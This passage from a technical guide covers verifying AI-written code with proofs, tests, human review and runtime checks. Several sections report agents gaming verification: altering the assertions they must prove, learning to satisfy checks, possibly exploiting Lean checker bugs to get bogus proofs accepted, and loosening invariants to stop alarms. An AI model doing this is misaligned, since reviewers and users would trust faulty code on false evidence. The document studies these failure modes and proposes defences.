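Real contradictions are harder to see because they usually involve several assumptions that look sensible separately. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, found one while translating a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. A language model had judged the translated statement faithful to the original. But the statement made two assumptions about the zeros of certain functions that could not both be true, one about their order and one about the list of zeros being complete.

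Mei and Douglas now replace each theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and check whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other.

They combine this test with model judges and numerical spot checks. Of 471 statements, some deliberately wrong, the combination accepted 105, of which five were wrong (4.8%). A single GPT-5.5 judge accepted 178, of which 28 were wrong (15.7%). The combination also flagged 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for the single judge, so it creates much more work for reviewers. The statements were mathematical formulas, and the rates could differ for program specifications.

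### Unproved assumptions and altered claims

```dafny
method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (m: int) ensures m in xs
{ m := 0; assume {:axiom} m in xs; }
```

The `assume` statement grants exactly what the method was supposed to establish.

Assumptions are useful placeholders while a proof is being written, but a verifier can report success while some remain. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) used Claude to verify a doubly linked list in Rust, where each element points to its neighbours on both sides. Claude reduced the number of assumptions from 75 to 11, and the verifier, Verus, then reported 45 verified items and no errors. All 11 remaining assumptions concerned whether the chain of pointers matched the sequence it was meant to represent. This match is a central part of a linked list's correctness, but the line "45 verified, 0 errors" does not show that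 it is unproved.

An agent can also change the claim it is supposed to prove. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave open-weight models 630 C programs, each containing an assertion to prove. The models had to add the loop invariants and other annotations that the verifier needed. Because they returned the whole program, they could also alter the code or the assertion.

Xu and colleagues compared the structure of each returned program with the original and checked that every original assertion remained. Depending on the model, 9% to 63% of the outputs for older programs failed these checks, as did 18% to 73% of those for newer programs. Excluding the failed outputs lowered the measured success rates by about a fifth on average.

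Many of the changes were probably harmless, such as turning a variable into a named constant. In the clearest case of an altered claim, the original assertion required every element of an array to be 0, and the model's version allowed a 1 at some positions above 16 million. The array had fewer than 100,000 elements, so the two assertions are equivalent in that program. But the verifier would also have accepted a change that hid a fault. As with property-based tests, it is safest to keep the claim in a file that the agent can't edit.

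### A false model of the surroundings

```dafny
method Middle(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int) ensures m == (a + b) / 2
{ m := (a + b) / 2; }
```

Dafny's integers have no upper limit, and the proof is sound for them. Suppose someone copies the method into Java and uses 32-bit integers, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. The sum of 2,000,000,000 and 2,000,000,000 then wraps round to a negative number, and the computed middle is −147,483,648.

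Everything a proof takes for granted makes up its trusted base. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, list three parts for the no-crash proofs that Anthropic and Theorem published for open-source libraries:

- The theorem, and the fuzz-test entry point it describes, must express the right claim.
- The models of the RISC-V chip and of Linux must match the real ones.
- The Rocq proof checker must be sound, and so must the compiler, operating system and hardware that it runs on.

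Lim and colleagues worry most about the entry points, because each one usually calls the library in a single fixed order. In an example they constructed, a library opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The reading function mistakenly limits each request to the total size of the stream instead of the amount left. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The entry point reads only once, so a proof that it never crashes is valid but misses the bug.

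Anthropic and Theorem's published proofs may leave similar gaps. Across 29 of the libraries, the entry points name an average of 22.1% of the available functions, and in cJSON only 6.5%. These figures count only the functions named in the entry points, so a proof may also cover other functions that those call.

As a remedy, Lim and colleagues had agents write entry points that turn the input into any legal sequence of calls, skipping illegal steps such as reading from a stream after closing it. On average, these entry points mention 89.3% of the functions. Lim and colleagues have published the entry points as a challenge but not yet proved them. The proofs will be harder because they must cover sequences of any length. Fuzzers can use the entry points now, and Lim and colleagues say that this has already exposed new bugs.

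### Faults in and around proved software

Faults can remain after a successful proof, as in lean-zip, the version of zlib that agents built in Lean. The agents had proved that compressing and then decompressing any file under one gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes then had a Claude agent attack the program with fuzzers and other tools over a weekend.

In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory faults in the verified code. It did find that the archive reader, which nobody had verified, could make the program run out of memory. It also found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. Both bugs can affect lean-zip users, because they run the archive reader and the runtime along with the verified code.

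Code that calls a verified component can also break that component's preconditions. In *Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)*, Singh (2026) found three bugs next to a formally verified part of a cryptographic system. All three arose because the code relied on its callers to supply well-formed inputs.

The proof checker can also be at fault. Kleppmann's case for letting an untrusted agent write proofs depends on the checker rejecting bad ones, and in 2026 Lean sometimes failed to do so. According to Openwall (2026), in July someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns whole numbers. Both Lean's kernel and a separately written checker accepted it. Three days later another programmer traced the result to a bug in the kernel. A false proof could exploit the bug without using `sorry`, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions would not reveal the problem.

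In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a bug in Lean that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear to have been checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

An honest agent is unlikely to find bugs like these by accident, but an agent rewarded in training for getting proofs accepted might well find one. Keeping the proof files and rechecking them with each new version of the checker is an easy precaution.

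### Checks to run on a proof

The simplest check is to compare the specification and the program with the versions the agent received, as Xu and colleagues did. Keles reports that a tool called Comparator is becoming the standard way to validate a new Lean proof.

The next step is to list every assumption. Lean can print the ones a theorem depends on. In Dafny or Verus, a text search for `assume` and `axiom` is a good start, though Verus has other ways to skip a proof. Someone should be able to justify each assumption that remains. The Collatz case shows that an empty list doesn't rule out a bug in the checker.

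Then try the specification on outputs that are known to be right or wrong. For `Largest`, the list `[5, 3, 7]` and three outputs are enough to try both postconditions:

| Output | `m` is in the list | No element is larger than `m` | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (right) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 5 (wrong) | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| 8 (wrong) | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

The wrong outputs should include some that are nearly correct, since almost any specification rejects obviously wrong ones. Agarwal and colleagues used an average of more than 200 tests per problem and found that adding tests kept exposing more wrong specifications, although each addition helped less than the one before.

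Another way to produce wrong outputs is to plant faults in the program, as in mutation testing. If `>` is changed to `<` in `Largest` and Dafny still accepts the method, the specification permits that fault. A rejection is weaker evidence that the specification rules the fault out, because the change may only have broken a loop invariant. Running the altered program and checking whether its wrong answers violate the specification is a better test.

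To look for contradictory preconditions, ask the verifier to prove something false from them:

```dafny
lemma Impossible(xs: seq<int>) requires 0 < |xs| < 1 ensures false
{ }
```

If Dafny accepts this, the preconditions contradict each other. A rejection doesn't prove that they're consistent, because Dafny can fail to find a contradiction. A single input that satisfies every precondition does prove it, as `[5]` does for the original requirement that the list isn't empty. That input should be one the program would really receive, because consistent preconditions can still exclude most valid inputs.

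None of these checks can reveal a false model of the machine or a bug in nearby unverified code. Finding those errors still requires ordinary tests and fuzzing of the finished program, including the parts that nobody has proved.

Keles recommends that developers stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved and the things they have trusted. For lean-zip, they would say that decompression is proved to reverse compression for files under one gigabyte, provided that Lean and its runtime work correctly. They would also say that nobody has verified the archive reader.

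## Deciding whether to accept the code

Someone deciding whether to accept an agent's change usually has the request, the change and a list of checks that passed. How strongly that list supports accepting the change depends on how often the agent's changes are faulty and how many of the faults the checks catch.

### What a passed check is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of an agent's changes are faulty, and that a check detects 70% of the faulty ones and never rejects a correct one. Out of 1,000 changes, 200 are faulty, and the check passes 60 of these and all 800 correct ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a passing change is faulty is 60/860, or about 7%, down from 20% before the check.

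If the agent has learned to satisfy the check and detection falls to 20%, then 160 faulty changes pass, and the chance that a passing change is faulty rises to 160/960, or about 17%. The reviewer still sees a passed check, but it is now very weak evidence that the change is correct.

| Situation | Faulty changes that pass, out of 200 | Chance that a passed change is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 200 | 20% |
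| Check detects 70% | 60 | 7% |
| Agent has learned to satisfy the check, which detects 20% | 160 | 17% |
| Check detects 70%, but the agent gets three tries | 131 | 14% |
| Two independent checks, each detecting 70% | 18 | 2% |

The row with three tries assumes that the agent can't do the 200 tasks and submits a new fault each time, so the probability that at least one try passes is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. An agent that uses the failures to repair its code would do better, but the number of attempts is still worth recording. The last row assumes that the two checks miss different faults. If both are based on the same misreading of the task, the second catches no additional faults and the figure stays at 7%.

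False alarms barely change the chance that a passing change is incorrect. If the check also rejected 10% of correct changes, that chance would rise from 7% to 8%. But 36% of the rejected changes would then be correct, and an agent might break them while trying to make them pass.

Nobody knows the true detection rate, and estimates based on planted faults can be too high. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system in which an agent's task counts as finished only when a separate check accepts the result. The researchers tested their checks by damaging correct results in known ways, then repaired the checks that accepted damaged results. The repaired checks rejected all 209 damaged results. When the researchers tried new kinds of damage without changing the checks again, the checks accepted 23.3% of the damaged results. If 20% of changes are faulty, that raises the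 chance that a change that passes is faulty from almost zero to 5.5%.

They also found 47 vacuous checks that had already passed review. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations to known law reports, so it never examined citations to invented reports.

### Reading a specification instead of the code

Kleppmann expects that people will eventually read only the specification of AI-written code, just as programmers seldom read the machine code a compiler produces. Eisele is more cautious. In *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java* (2026), Eisele had an agent write a small stock-keeping program, a formal model of it and a proof, and warns that one misunderstanding can appear in all three. Even a program that refuses every order satisfies the sensible-looking rule "stock never becomes negative".

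Experiments give some support to the cautious view. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, 86 programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but caught only about half of the incorrect ones. About half of the assertions were incorrect, so when a participant called one correct, it was correct only about 59% of the time. Participants were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. More experienced programmers did no better, and explanations in plain English didn't help overall.

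The assertion that the most participants failed to recognise as wrong tested a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without repeats. For `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]` the right answer is `[1]`, but the assertion required `[1, 1]`. Only 10% of the participants who saw it realised it was wrong.

Experts can make mistakes on the same task. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a Dafny specification for it that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists and none to be repeated, so an empty list always satisfied it. A program found this flaw by altering correct outputs and checking whether the specification rejected them.

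More complex notation is probably harder still. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether specifications for robots playing capture the flag would always lead to a win. Participants chose from three answers and were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. They tended to approve specifications that allowed a loss. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but rewriting the formulas in English made no significant difference. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), conducted at Bosch, 18 of the 39 people who gave a rating said contradictions in formal specifications were hard to understand.

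Careful expert reading does find mistakes that proofs miss. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuXSpec*, produced 300 specifications in Lean, each with one version to read and another that could run on test cases. They then tried to prove that the two versions agreed. One of the researchers also compared every specification with the original problem, and had to back up each reported error with a failing example. Fourteen specifications turned out to be wrong:

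| How the error came to light | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Reading only | 9 |
| Attempted proof only | 2 |
| Both | 3 |

In the nine cases that only reading exposed, both versions contained the same mistake, so the proof that they agreed was valid. One of the two that the reader missed lacked a pair of brackets. It looked right, but Lean grouped the symbols differently and the specification rejected every output. These counts exclude any errors that both methods missed.

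People seem to do better when they can choose between concrete alternatives. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tested TiCoder with 15 programmers. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests, and TiCoder looks for a test that about half of the candidates pass. The user says whether the test is right, and TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer. Participants who only had the candidate programs judged them correctly 40% of the time. Those who first approved or rejected two tests were right 84% of the time and reported less mental effort. Some of the gain may have come from having fewer programs to read.

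Participants who had to supply the expected output themselves were right 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement on 40%. One test asked for the smallest number missing from `[1, 2, 4, 6]`, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the answer 0 approved it, but half of those who had to work it out wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that some people would also have approved a test with the wrong answer, 3. In *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), 18 computer science students were more accurate on multiple-choice questions about what a program should do than on questions about its inputs and outputs.

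None of these experiments had one group read some code and another group read its specification, so they don't settle whether the specification is easier to review. A specification is usually shorter, but people readily approve a plausible formula, so it helps to test the specification on wrong outputs too. Checking whether an empty list would pass is enough to reveal the flaw in the "strong" specification above.

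### What the checks leave out

Many bugs come from unstated requirements. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, examined about 200 bugs from each of two models on a set of Python tasks. They judged that a user could spot 82% to 83% of them in a plain-English description of what the code did. Vague requests caused 44% to 47% of those bugs. In some cases the code dropped records the user wanted to keep, or returned a default value when it should have reported an error.

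In Lahiri's example, removing duplicates from `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` could mean keeping one 2, or removing both and returning `[1, 3, 4]`. Each reading can have its own correct program, passing property-based test and valid proof, so only the user can say which is right.

Yuan and colleagues built a system that exposes such choices by translating code into structured English, comparing it with the request and asking the user about possible mismatches. The share of correct programs rose from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the model and the tasks. In most of these tests, however, a language model that had the correct solution played the user. The trial with real users had only eight people and eight tasks.

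Automatic checks are also largely unable to assess maintainability, meaning how easily people can understand and change the code later. For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners. One could no longer change parts of a system because it was impossible to trace why those parts were where they were. Another described code that was "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". Teams can automate some rules, such as which parts of a program may depend on which, but one interviewee said that design trade-offs and long-term maintainability often couldn't be checked this way. It is less clear that AI makes the problem worse. Stolze and Strässle cite an experiment with 151 professional developers that found no significant difference in maintainability between code written with and without AI.

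Code can also have side effects that no property checks for, such as when a sorting function copies customers' data to a log. Running the tests in an isolated environment that records file and network access would expose the copying if it happened during the tests. If it happens only under a rare condition that the tests don't trigger, someone has to find it by reading the code.

### How much checking a change needs

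The right amount of checking depends on how much harm a fault could do. After the 70% check above, a change still has a 7% chance of being faulty. A second, independent check that detects 70% of the remaining faults would have about a 4.9% chance of catching a fault in that change. The second check is therefore worth up to $49 per change if a fault costs $1,000, and up to about $49,000 if a fault costs $1 million.

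Practitioners already make this distinction informally. A software architect told Stolze and Strässle that nobody may need to understand the individual lines of a short-lived prototype, whereas a database migration requires someone to understand every statement. The following levels are a reasonable starting point:

| Kind of change | Examples | Checks | What a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is small and easy to undo | Prototype, internal chart, page layout | Example tests | The request, and the result in use |
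| Other people or programs rely on the result | Price calculation, file conversion, shared library | Example tests and independently written properties | The properties, the generators and a few worked examples |
| A fault could do serious or permanent harm, or help an attacker | Access control, cryptography, code that reads files from strangers | All of the above, fuzzing, and a proof of the most important properties | The full specification, every assumption in the proof, and any critical code the proof doesn't cover |

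"Independently written" means that the properties come from a person or model that has not seen the code, and that the agent can't edit them. The level should depend on what the code can affect, because a one-line change to a permission check can do more damage than 5,000 lines of a prototype. A person should set the level before the agent starts.

Proof isn't practical for every change in the bottom row. A database migration, for example, depends on the data already in the database and on the database software. A team can instead test the migration on a copy of the database, compare record counts and totals before and after, prepare a way to undo it, and have someone read every statement in it.

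For a change in the middle or bottom row, the procedure could go like this:

1. Before the agent writes code, ask it to list the decisions that the request leaves open. For each important one, a person picks the right output from two or three examples.
2. Have someone else, or another model, write the properties from the clarified request. Try them on outputs known to be right and wrong.
3. Run the checks outside the agent's reach on inputs generated after it submits the code, and record how many attempts it needed.
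4. If an AI reviewer also takes part, require both the reviewer and the fixed checks to approve the change. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that this can't let through more faulty work than the fixed checks alone, although it can reject more correct work.
5. Have a person do the reading in the table, then release the change to a few users first if possible.

Whatever the level, a person should read the request as the agent received it, any edits to tests, properties or their settings, and any permissions or outside software that the change adds. These are usually short. If a team expects to keep the code for years, someone also needs to read enough of it to judge whether the team could change it without the agent.

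### Checking invariants after release

The properties can stay in use once the program is running. Lahiri notes that runtime checks cover every execution in production, at the price of some speed, but detect an error only when it actually occurs. They come in several forms:

- An **assertion** is a condition at one point in the code, such as "stock is at least 0 here".
- A **contract** attaches preconditions and postconditions to a function. A broken precondition points to a fault in the calling code, and a broken postcondition to a fault in the function.
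- A **monitor** watches the system as it runs, for example by comparing stock with deliveries minus sales every hour.

This contract checks one postcondition of `my_sort`:

```python
def checked_sort(xs):
    original = list(xs)
    ys = my_sort(xs)
    if Counter(ys) != Counter(original):
        raise RuntimeError("sorting changed the elements")
    return ys
```

The check needs no generator because users supply the inputs, and a list of customers' ages will soon contain a repeat. It uses `if` and `raise` because Python skips `assert` statements when run with the `-O` option.

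Runtime checks can also catch faults that depend on timing. In a deliberately faulty version of Eisele's program, a reservation checks that stock is above 0 and then subtracts 1 in a separate step. If two customers order the last item at the same moment, both can pass the check before either subtraction, and stock falls to −1. Eisele ran a property-based test of the subtraction rule on 1,000 stock levels, but a test like that can't reveal this fault because it never has two customers ordering at once. A runtime check on the new stock level would catch it, and the program could then add the item back to stock and refuse the second order.

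Some checks are too slow to run on every call. Confirming that a packing program used the fewest possible bins can take far longer than the packing itself, so the program might check only a random 1% of its calls. If a fault affects 100 calls in a day, the chance of catching it that day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Developers should decide in advance what happens when a check fails:

- If the next step would be hard to undo, such as a payment or a deletion, the program should stop before taking it.
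- If a trusted alternative exists, the program can switch to it. `checked_sort` could return `sorted(original)` and report the failure.
- If stopping would do more harm than continuing, as it might in a patient monitor, the program should keep running in the safest way it can and alert someone at once. Shutting down a whole service is also risky if an attacker can trigger the failure on purpose.

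In each case, the program should record the input, leaving out personal data where possible, so that developers can reproduce the failure and add it to the tests. If the failures began with a recent change, the quickest remedy is usually to restore the previous version. An agent can then investigate. The invariant may be wrong, as happened when a receiver reported more satellites than the developers of the GPS program gpsd had allowed for. But a person should approve any change to the invariant, because loosening it is also the easiest way for an agent to stop the alarm.
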